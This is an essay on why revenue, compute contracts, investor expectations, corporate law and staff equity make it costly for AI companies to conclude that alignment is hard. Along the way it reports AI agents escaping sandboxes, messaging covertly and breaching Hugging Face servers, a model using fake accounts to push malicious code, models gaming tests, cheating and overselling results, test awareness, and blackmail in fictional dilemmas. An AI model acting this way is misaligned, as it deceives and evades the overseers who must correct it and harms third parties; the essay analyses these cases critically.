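# Incentives that make it costly for AI companies to conclude that alignment is hard

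## What would it mean for an AI company to conclude that alignment is hard?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They are also the main judges of whether anyone can make such models safe. A company that judged present safety methods inadequate could lose revenue, its investors' trust, much of its employees' wealth and its place in a race against rivals. With that much at stake, even people who are trying to be honest may find it hard to reach that judgement. But "alignment is hard" can mean several things, and a company could accept some of them with almost no loss.

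### Alignment and the hard world

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, adds in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that an aligned model respects the limits its developers have set. Alignment is difficult because engineers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. They adjust it repeatedly so that its outputs score well on some measure, but a model can score well without doing what the engineers meant. In an old example, included in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking.

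Anyone watching the boat can see that something has gone wrong, but with a more capable system the failure may be invisible. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the company's strategy, compares this to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's.

A hard world is one in which present alignment methods, even with foreseeable improvements, will not work in time for much more capable systems. Alignment may still be possible in a hard world. For example, a good method might arrive in thirty years, but the dangerous systems in five. A hard world also may not look hard at first, because weak systems may behave well under methods that later fail.

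Anthropic's 2023 document divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, are already largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic also mentioned a "near-pessimistic" case, which might call for halting AI progress while safety research catches up. Of the four, this is the closest to the hard world as just defined. When readers asked in an online discussion how likely each scenario was, an Anthropic employee declined to give an official figure but estimated that the average view inside the company was close to an even spread. The employee wrote that a one-in-three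 chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying".

### Noticing, concluding, saying and acting

People often conflate four steps in a company's response to evidence: someone notices the evidence, someone draws a conclusion from it, the company states that conclusion publicly, and the company changes course. At OpenAI in the summer of 2026, weeks separated these steps.

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit vulnerable software. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, inside isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out through a server for installing software packages, left one another messages on it, and searched the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for the answers to their test. About 1,200 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation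 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The immediate harm was limited, but in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), observers describe the incident as the first real instance of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

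As early as late May, an internal team had noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the improvised message board. Noticing such things takes staff time and computing power, which a rich company can spare.

Drawing the conclusion took much longer. When the overloaded package server failed in early July, the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or recognize what the agents' communication meant. The security team fixed one vulnerability and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed. OpenAI blames weak procedures for passing warnings upward, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone deliberately ignored the problem. Still, drawing a conclusion has consequences that making an observation does not. A manager who finds a server fault can repair it and carry on, but one who decides that the agents are misaligned has to justify carrying on at all.

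In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the affair "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. It briefly mentioned alignment as one of the things to strengthen. On 26 August, the company described the same behaviour as misaligned and the incident as a "warning shot". Five weeks of investigation may well explain the whole difference. But the August description is riskier to publish, because customers, regulators and investors can all read it as a reason to doubt the product as well as its security.

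Concluding that alignment is hard can also mean changing what the company does. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Axios reported that OpenAI was also delaying the release of its next model, Astra.

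The steps need not come in this order. A company may act out of caution before it has concluded anything, or reach a conclusion and keep it private. So a company's published research on misbehaving models shows only that it notices the misbehavior, not that it would draw a conclusion that would cost it money.

### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The weak conclusion is that alignment is not solved yet and needs more time or effort. A company might write, "Alignment remains an open problem, and we are expanding our research on it as our models become more capable." The strong conclusion is that the available methods will not align the systems companies are now building, so nobody should build them for now. A company would then have to write something like, "We do not expect any of our methods to align the models we were training, so we have stopped."

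A company risks little by making the weaker claim that alignment is unsolved, because much of the field already accepts it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states, "Alignment is not solved." Anthropic said in 2023 that no one knew how to train very powerful systems to be robustly helpful, honest and harmless, and used this as part of its case for existing. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, so people who cared about safety needed to work on such systems, and a safety-minded organisation had to be able to build or obtain them. On that reasoning, a harder problem makes a careful company at the frontier more valuable, provided the problem is not hopeless.

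The weak conclusion can also hurt a company. OpenAI paused because it had reached something like that conclusion, and the pause did hurt it. But OpenAI could name what would end the pause (stronger isolation, wider monitoring, and more evidence of alignment), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

A company that reaches the strong conclusion cannot respond by spending more on its present safety methods, because it has concluded that those methods will fail. The conclusion rules out the next product and probably the one after that. It also removes the argument for working at the frontier, at least for a company that went there to make the technology safe.

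Some positions fall between these two. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human ratings and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a series of lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports his view that nobody can yet count on any proposed fix, that building AI as fast as possible would carry roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover, and that the world should probably slow down now. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to slow frontier AI development, but he believes that safe AI is achievable. The two men want partly similar things despite quite different beliefs, so a company's support for slowing down does not show which conclusion it has reached.

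### A promise that depends on a belief

Anthropic has said publicly what it would do if it reached the strong conclusion. In the 2023 document, it promised that in a pessimistic scenario it would gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons was that he believes AI can be built safely, and he added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

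Such a promise takes effect only if the company comes to believe that alignment is hard, and the company would lose by keeping it. If a company instead promises to stop when a model fails a stated test, outsiders can look up the result and point out that the promise now applies. (Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause unilaterally, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists among the company's abandoned commitments in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was closer to this kind.) But outsiders can't look up what Anthropic's leaders believe. Those leaders could make the promise sincerely and never have to keep it, even if alignment is hard, because they never come to believe that it is. The same is true of OpenAI, which in August spoke of "pacing capabilities when needed", because OpenAI decides when the need exists.

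The two Anthropic statements also seem to place the burden of proof differently. In 2023 the company wrote that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario "unless we have sufficient evidence that we are not". The staff member in the online discussion went further, writing that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario. A natural reading of Amodei's sentence is that work continues until the company believes safety is out of reach. Someone who is unsure would therefore hold back under the 2023 rule but go ahead under the 2026 one. However, Amodei's remark was a clause in brackets rather than a policy, and the 2023 document did not specify what acting on its assumption would involve while the company kept training models.

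Readers saw the problem of incentives early. Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, complained that the 2023 document did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders, employees, former employees or the organisation itself. In his note *Anthropic*, last updated that April, he wrote that all of them would face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim that they would resist needed a long justification. Commenters in the online discussion raised a similar worry about racing, though some credited Anthropic with holding back its first model when a release would have brought it attention and money.

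By 2026, people disagreed about whether current models were well aligned. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt observed that many AI company employees think they are. In his own work, however, the models oversold results, played down problems and sometimes cheated on hard tasks. He attributed part of the gap between his experience and Anthropic's published descriptions to his unusual way of using the models, and part to Anthropic's reliance on its own measurements. He named commercial incentives as one possible cause of the rest. He presented this as a suspicion, but it matters because a promise to stop would depend on what a company believes about alignment.

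### Why the evidence leaves room for judgement

Incentives have little effect on a judgement when the evidence settles it. In late 2026 the evidence on alignment settles very little, as the Hugging Face incident shows. OpenAI reported that its monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, were not running on the tests involved and would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure could also fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software. Someone who focuses on these facts will see a failure of safeguards, which engineers can repair. But an aligned model is supposed to behave well even when nobody is watching, and OpenAI also found that illicit probing and unauthorised messages became more common as training went on. Some agents refused to join in, while others described an action in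 their reasoning as probably unauthorised and took it anyway. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that the incident was a major warning shot, and perhaps the last.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which makes it harder for tests to settle such disputes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets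 were simulated. Newer Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Test awareness also complicates comparisons between companies. The security firm Gray Swan measured how often models gamed a task for a better score. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for two Claude models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Astra had the lowest rate, but OpenAI's own safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, records more signs of test awareness in Astra than in its predecessor. Such signs are not enough to discount a good score, however. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*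 describes models that reason a great deal about how they are graded but respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

Findings about training are also mixed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic on older models that sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in very similar dilemmas cut its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave admirable reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A far smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on their own ethical problems, worked as well on the dilemmas and better on a separate, broader assessment. So some alignment training does carry over to new situations, as one would hope if alignment is not hard. But Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which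 studies the inner workings of models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". People also disagree about how much encouraging results matter. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neuron directions he audited in one language model had a single main job, far more order than most researchers had expected. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *I Can See Everything*. One OpenAI employee thought that alignment could now start to become a "normal science", while interpretability specialists, by one observer's count, mostly called the result fine.

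## What would the conclusion cost in revenue, and what are investors owed?

Before Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, US law required it to disclose its finances in a prospectus (Form S-1) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on 26 October and amended it in November. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, so Anthropic's figures give the best available estimate of what a frontier company would lose if it reached the strong conclusion and stopped building new models.

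### Sales that depend on the next model

Anthropic's revenue was $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). If the company stopped training, it could keep selling its existing models and might at first look more profitable. In the first half of the year, it earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent only $2.4 billion on serving customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66% of its computing costs went to training, research and its own use of Claude.

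But the customers might not stay. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warned in a draft of the prospectus that many of its large clients had no long-term contract. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all build or sell competing models. A business that buys Claude through one of these marketplaces can switch to a rival model without changing supplier.

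Anthropic's third quarter suggests how much its sales depend on having a popular model. Its revenue grew by 47%, down from 144% in the second quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Zvi Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to people disliking several versions of Claude while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic released a better model, Opus 5.5, in September. During October its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion to about $81 billion, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*. The timing fits Mowshowitz's explanation, though Anthropic also lacked the computing power to meet all the demand that summer. Sales still grew in the third quarter, so a few months with an unpopular model did not drive customers away in large numbers.

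A permanent stop would be much worse, because Anthropic's plans depend on using AI to build better AI. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

### The computing contracts

A company that stopped training would still owe money for computers it had ordered years before. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and some of its contracts run for decades. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that newspapers published very different totals for these commitments partly because they worked from different drafts and partly because they counted different things.

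| Total | Who counted, and from what | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $450 billion | The Wall Street Journal, from a draft prospectus | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years |
| At least $518 billion | Reuters, on 29 September, from a confidential draft | Expected spending over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or owed regardless of use |
| Up to $807 billion | MarketWatch and The New York Times, in late October | Known deals, with minimums, upper limits and estimates added together |
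| $895.4 billion | Anthropic, in its amendment of 2 November | Signed purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic, in its amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in compute commitments, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the total may never come due. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier $895.4 billion total belonged to agreements that Anthropic or a supplier could end, or that depended on conditions such as the supplier securing financing. But only $4.3 billion of that was due in the first year,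 so nearly all the first-year bills are firm. Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed price, which the total excludes.

Anthropic would still be bound by most of these contracts if it concluded that alignment is hard. It owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums whether or not it uses their machines, and it can generally leave only if the supplier breaks the agreement. But either side can leave the contract with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. That contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. The $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June would cover that bill alone for about 42 months, which is longer than the contract is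 due to run.

Anthropic might also recover some money by passing unused capacity to others, if its suppliers agreed. Chips are scarce, so rivals would want them, but a company that had stopped because AI was too dangerous would then be helping its rivals build it. If every company stopped at once, the chips would sell for far less. Google's specialised chips also carry a higher re-leasing risk than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them, according to Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

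### New capital and the share price

To pay these bills, Anthropic needs its annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*. Until then it may need investors, and several have attached conditions to their money. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed $20 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, also with conditions. Anthropic can also cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) to the chipmaker Broadcom. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert them into shares at 85% of the market price. So if a stop cut sales enough to miss those conditions, Anthropic would have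 to borrow more, and on worse terms.

The share price depends even more on growth. When private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, the research firm PitchBook (2026) calculated that the price made sense only if revenue reached $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the third-quarter rate. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate and investors paid the same price for each dollar of 2030 sales, the company would be worth at most a fifth of that valuation. Anthropic listed in November at a much higher valuation.

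### An illustration: 3, 6 and 12 months without a new model

Suppose Anthropic releases nothing new from 1 October 2026. It starts with the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held at the end of September. This leaves out the money from the listing. Revenue starts at the third-quarter average of $5.65 billion a month, and a fifth of it goes to partners' fees and marketing. Computing costs $5.9 billion a month, which is $70.7 billion spread evenly over the year. Pay and all other expenses are a guess of $0.5 billion a month. In the mild case, customers stay and sales hold steady. In the harsh case, sales hold steady for three months and then fall by a tenth every month.

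| Months without a new model | Cash left, mild case | Cash left, harsh case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $126 billion | $126 billion |
| 6 | $121 billion | $118 billion |
| 12 | $110 billion | $94 billion |

Anthropic would lose money every month even in the mild case, because it ordered its computers expecting to keep growing. It would still be solvent after a year even in the harsh case, with sales down by about 60%. But its computing bills average nearly $10 billion a month from October 2027 to the end of 2030. If sales stayed level after the first year, the cash would run out about 19 months later in the mild case and 11 months later in the harsh one. Leaving the SpaceXAI contract or raising money from the listing would push those dates back.

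The valuation would therefore fall long before the company ran out of cash, because investors can reprice a share within minutes of learning that growth is over. But they may not react much to a short delay. Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus that it had put off training a new base model for more than a month to protect it better against theft, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports. It still sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. A temporary delay costs a company some sales, but announcing that it saw no way to build the next model safely would remove the growth that investors had paid for.

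### OpenAI, and labs inside larger firms

OpenAI faces the same kinds of costs, probably with less money to absorb them. Its losses deepened while Anthropic was making its first operating profit, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though such plans change quickly. OpenAI has filed a prospectus confidentially and postponed its listing to 2027. It has no daily share price yet, but telling investors before the listing that the next model may not be safe to build could make its shares harder to sell.

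Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab belong to companies that make most of their money from advertising, and xAI belongs to one that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. If the strong conclusion led one of these labs to stop work, its parent would probably survive. But the parents have also made large promises to investors based on AI. Google announced plans in June to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and in October Meta was seeking as much as $95 billion from investors.

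The head of such a lab would also have to convince a parent company with other interests in AI. Google owns part of Anthropic and expects at least $121.3 billion from it for cloud services, and SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic. Google could still earn money from Anthropic's models if DeepMind decided only that its own methods were failing, but if DeepMind decided that nobody's methods would work, Google would also have reason to doubt its investment in Anthropic and its largest cloud contracts.

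### What directors owe

Company law would let a board give up more money than people often suppose. Directors of an ordinary company in Delaware, where many large US firms are incorporated, must inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and act in good faith for the company and its stockholders (the duty of loyalty). Under the business judgment rule, a court will not normally second-guess directors who were informed, disinterested and honest, even if their decision lost a lot of money. A board that stopped training because it expected its next model to cause a disaster could argue that the disaster would also have harmed stockholders.

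An ordinary board would be in a weaker legal position if it said that it was protecting humanity at stockholders' expense. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware court refused to let the controlling owners of Craigslist, the classified advertising site, use defensive measures against a minority stockholder to preserve a public-service culture at the expense of the company's value. An ordinary board also has less freedom when someone wants to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, where Elon Musk offered so much that the directors would have had to sell even if they thought him the wrong owner. An AI company whose shares had collapsed after it stopped training would be a tempting target for a buyer who wanted to start again.

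Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against stockholders' interests. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its board must weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware's statute, an informed and disinterested decision about this balance satisfies the directors' duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Such a board could lawfully stop AI development and turn down a buyer who meant to resume it.

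The same lenient standard protects a board that carries on. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and in a listed company they must together hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so a small fund with safety concerns could bring a case. But the statute gives directors no duty towards the public that a member of the public could enforce. Most of the people able to complain to a court would therefore be people who lose money if the company stops. (Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, hold most of the power over its board, so ordinary stockholders could do little except sue or sell.)

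Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks the real test of such a company will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The law largely lets the directors decide whether to accept that cost. Any pressure on them to keep going comes mostly from investors, lenders and customers, who can leave without going to court.

### What a listed company has to disclose

Securities law governs what a company says to investors about its beliefs. A prospectus must not contain false statements about anything a reasonable investor would consider important, or omit such facts if the omission would make its statements misleading. Investors can sue the company over these errors without proving intent to deceive. Once listed, a company must also report every quarter and describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect its results. But it doesn't have to disclose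 every important fact immediately. In Macquarie v. Moab Partners (2024), the US Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, although a half-truth can.

If Anthropic decided to abandon its next flagship model, it could hardly discuss its prospects with investors without disclosing the decision. It is less clear whether it would have to disclose a belief held by a few of its leaders. In Omnicare (2015), the Supreme Court said that a statement of opinion in a prospectus can mislead if the speaker does not sincerely hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that investors would expect to hear. So a company may write that it believes advanced AI can be made safe, if it does believe this and has a fair basis for it. A memo in which its senior researchers concluded the opposite would be important evidence in a lawsuit.

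These rules did lead Anthropic to disclose more. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, the company left the table of its contractual obligations blank in several confidential drafts and its first public filing. It filled in the table a week later, in an amendment that also said it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its own safety framework for AI that dramatically speeds up progress. Anthropic also told investors that models' awareness of being tested significantly limits its ability to judge their safety, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports. Gadinis expects the questions that come with a public listing to promote openness as much as Anthropic's unusual structure does.

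The same rules can also make people careful about what they write. In 2018 Google found a flaw in Google+, its social network, that had exposed users' data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators, and the company kept quiet while its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a lawsuit over this go ahead, and the memo was central to the investors' case. The case gives companies a reason to disclose problems promptly, but a cautious lawyer could also conclude from it that staff should not write such memos.

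Delaware law, however, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. After Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream killed three people, the state's supreme court allowed a suit against the company's directors because the board had no system for monitoring food safety (Marchand v. Barnhill, 2019). An AI company's board would be unwise to avoid hearing about escaped agents or failed tests.

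The rules seem to encourage candour about events, contracts and thresholds defined in advance much more than about general judgements that no agreed test can settle. A company can report every incident accurately without anyone writing down what the incidents show as a whole, and its lawyers may prefer that nobody does.

### Can alarm be profitable?

Some people think AI companies instead profit from taking danger seriously. The simplest argument for this is that businesses do not want a model that deletes their files or lies about its work. Amodei has argued that companies want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, the market pays for some alignment research, and a company that ignored misbehaviour would lose sales to one that fixed it.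 A reputation for safety could also win customers in regulated industries such as banking and medicine.

This is a good reason to expect companies to find and fix the failures that customers notice, but a weaker reason to expect them to look for failures that customers never see, such as a model that behaves well only because its input looks like a test. Customers are also paying for a solved problem, so it helps a salesperson to say that the company found and corrected a flaw, but not that it doesn't know how to correct one.

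Some critics make the more cynical argument that warnings of catastrophe are a form of advertising, because they make AI sound powerful and may attract investors. In its prospectus, Anthropic described AI as a possible danger to humanity's existence and, in effect, as a $40 trillion opportunity. Others suspect that the aim is regulation, because a giant company can easily afford a licence or compulsory test that may ruin a small one. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of spreading fear to capture its regulators. The columnist Michael Hiltzik, who wrote *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), has argued that the rules the big AI companies propose amount to self-regulation.

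The argument that alarm is a sales technique is probably partly right. Investors bought Anthropic's shares eagerly despite nearly a hundred pages of risks. But if alarm were mainly a sales technique, we would expect the company to sound most alarmed when it was selling shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did the reverse, playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Caution has also cost it business. After it refused to lift limits on military use of its models, the US government designated it a supply chain risk, and the two sides are still in court.

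Even if the critics are entirely right, companies profit from the weak conclusion, that the technology is dangerous but they can handle it. A company can advertise a technology as dangerous only while it claims to be the one that can handle it, and regulation protects an established company only if the rules let it keep operating. A company does not gain customers by saying that its own next product should not exist.

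The strong conclusion could have some financial benefits. A company that stopped could avoid the lawsuits that would follow a catastrophe. But shareholders can lose no more than they put in, however much harm the company does, so the worst outcomes hardly affect what a share is worth. Mowshowitz jokes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's stock and bonds will perform identically. A start-up might raise money by arguing that everyone else's methods will fail, although it would have to promise that its own will work. And if every company had to halt, the leading one might keep its customers while spending much less on research, but it would still owe money for its computers and its shares would no longer offer growth.

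### Who can afford to stay at the frontier

Another argument does not require anyone to be biased. Training frontier models costs tens of billions of dollars a year, and investors supply that money to companies that expect to sell the next model. A company that reached the strong conclusion would stop raising money and drop out, so after some years the companies still at the frontier would all believe that safe AI was achievable, whether or not it was. Their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of experts who had not been filtered this way.

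A company has to attract money to stay at the frontier, whatever its founders want the money for. But the bluntest version of the argument, that only profit-seekers stay there, goes too far, since OpenAI began as a non-profit and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. It is also hard to name a frontier company that has dropped out because it thought alignment was too difficult, so the selection may have worked mainly on people who held that view and never started a company. The argument also doesn't show that the remaining companies are wrong about how hard alignment is.

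It does suggest that founders' good intentions give limited protection. Anthropic has enough cash to pause development for a year or more if its leaders choose to. To stay at the frontier after that, it would need money from customers and investors who expected it to start building again.

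## What would it cost the people who work there?

Staff at a frontier AI company usually own part of it, so their savings shrink when its value falls. Many took the job because they thought it would make AI safer. If their company reached the strong conclusion, they could lose a lot of money and would also have to ask whether their work had done harm.

### How staff come to own shares

Young technology companies pay employees partly in equity, meaning part ownership of the company. An employee may get stock options, each a right to buy one share at roughly its price on the day of the grant. If the share price rises, the employee pays the old price and keeps the difference. Newer employees often get restricted stock units instead, which are promises of shares. Both vest, meaning the employee comes to own them on a schedule, typically over four years with nothing in the first few months. Employees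 who leave usually keep what has vested and lose the rest.

A private company's shares don't trade on an open market, so staff who want to sell usually have to wait for a tender offer, in which investors or the company buy their shares at a set price. The company decides who may sell and how much. When Anthropic held one in May 2025, people who had worked there for two years could sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

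### What they hold

The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reports that people with Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, about $73 billion of it vested. Options granted up to 2023 cost an average of 52 cents each to exercise, so someone with 100,000 of them could pay $52,000 for shares worth $8.3 million at November's offer price of $83.

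The prospectus doesn't show how much each person holds, so outsiders have to estimate it. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold more than $1 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The research firm Sacra counted only vested shares and estimated that there were about 2,800 millionaires, including former employees. The average holding is about $44 million.

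Most of this wealth is still on paper. Employees other than the founders could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, and may sell another 35% once Anthropic reports its results for 2026. Until then, nearly all their wealth depends on the share price. Some had earlier chances to sell, at prices that later looked low. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that a tender offer in April 2026 paid $25.91 a share, and that Amodei was among the sellers. Seven months later, the shares sold for more than three times as much.

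OpenAI hasn't published how much equity its staff hold, but its tender offers give some idea. Mint's *OpenAI staff cashed out 6.6 billion dollars in one day, says report* says that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of about $11 million each, and that around 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million. It adds that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told a court that his own stake was worth about $30 billion. According to Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion more in August 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. An employee with $11 million in the bank would be financially secure even if there were bad news about the next model, though people who sold the maximum may still have much more money in shares.

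Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can sell their vested shares on the stock market, and the share price depends less on whether the next AI model is released because most of the revenue comes from advertising. But Meta has offered some top researchers pay packages worth $300 million, and few employers would pay that much to someone who thought the work should stop.

If Anthropic accepted the strong conclusion and stopped growing, it would be worth at most about $190 billion on PitchBook's figures. At that price, the average employee's holding would shrink from $44 million to about $6 million, which is still a fortune but a loss of about $38 million.

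However, an engineer who decides that alignment is hopeless loses no money unless they resign and forfeit unvested shares, or persuade enough colleagues to make the company stop. So the financial pressure on an ordinary employee's private opinion is weaker than the sums suggest, and the pressure against resigning is stronger. A chief executive could lose money just by coming to believe that alignment is hopeless, because that opinion may become the company's.

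### OpenAI's exit agreements

For several years OpenAI also used shares to keep people quiet after they left. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life, and signers broke it if they even admitted that it existed, according to a passage of her report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

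Employees normally think of vested shares as pay they have already earned and the company can't take back. OpenAI gave some departing employees only seven days to sign their exit agreements. When one of them refused and looked for a lawyer, the company told him he would be excluded from future tender offers. He would still have owned his shares, but he might not have been able to sell them for years.

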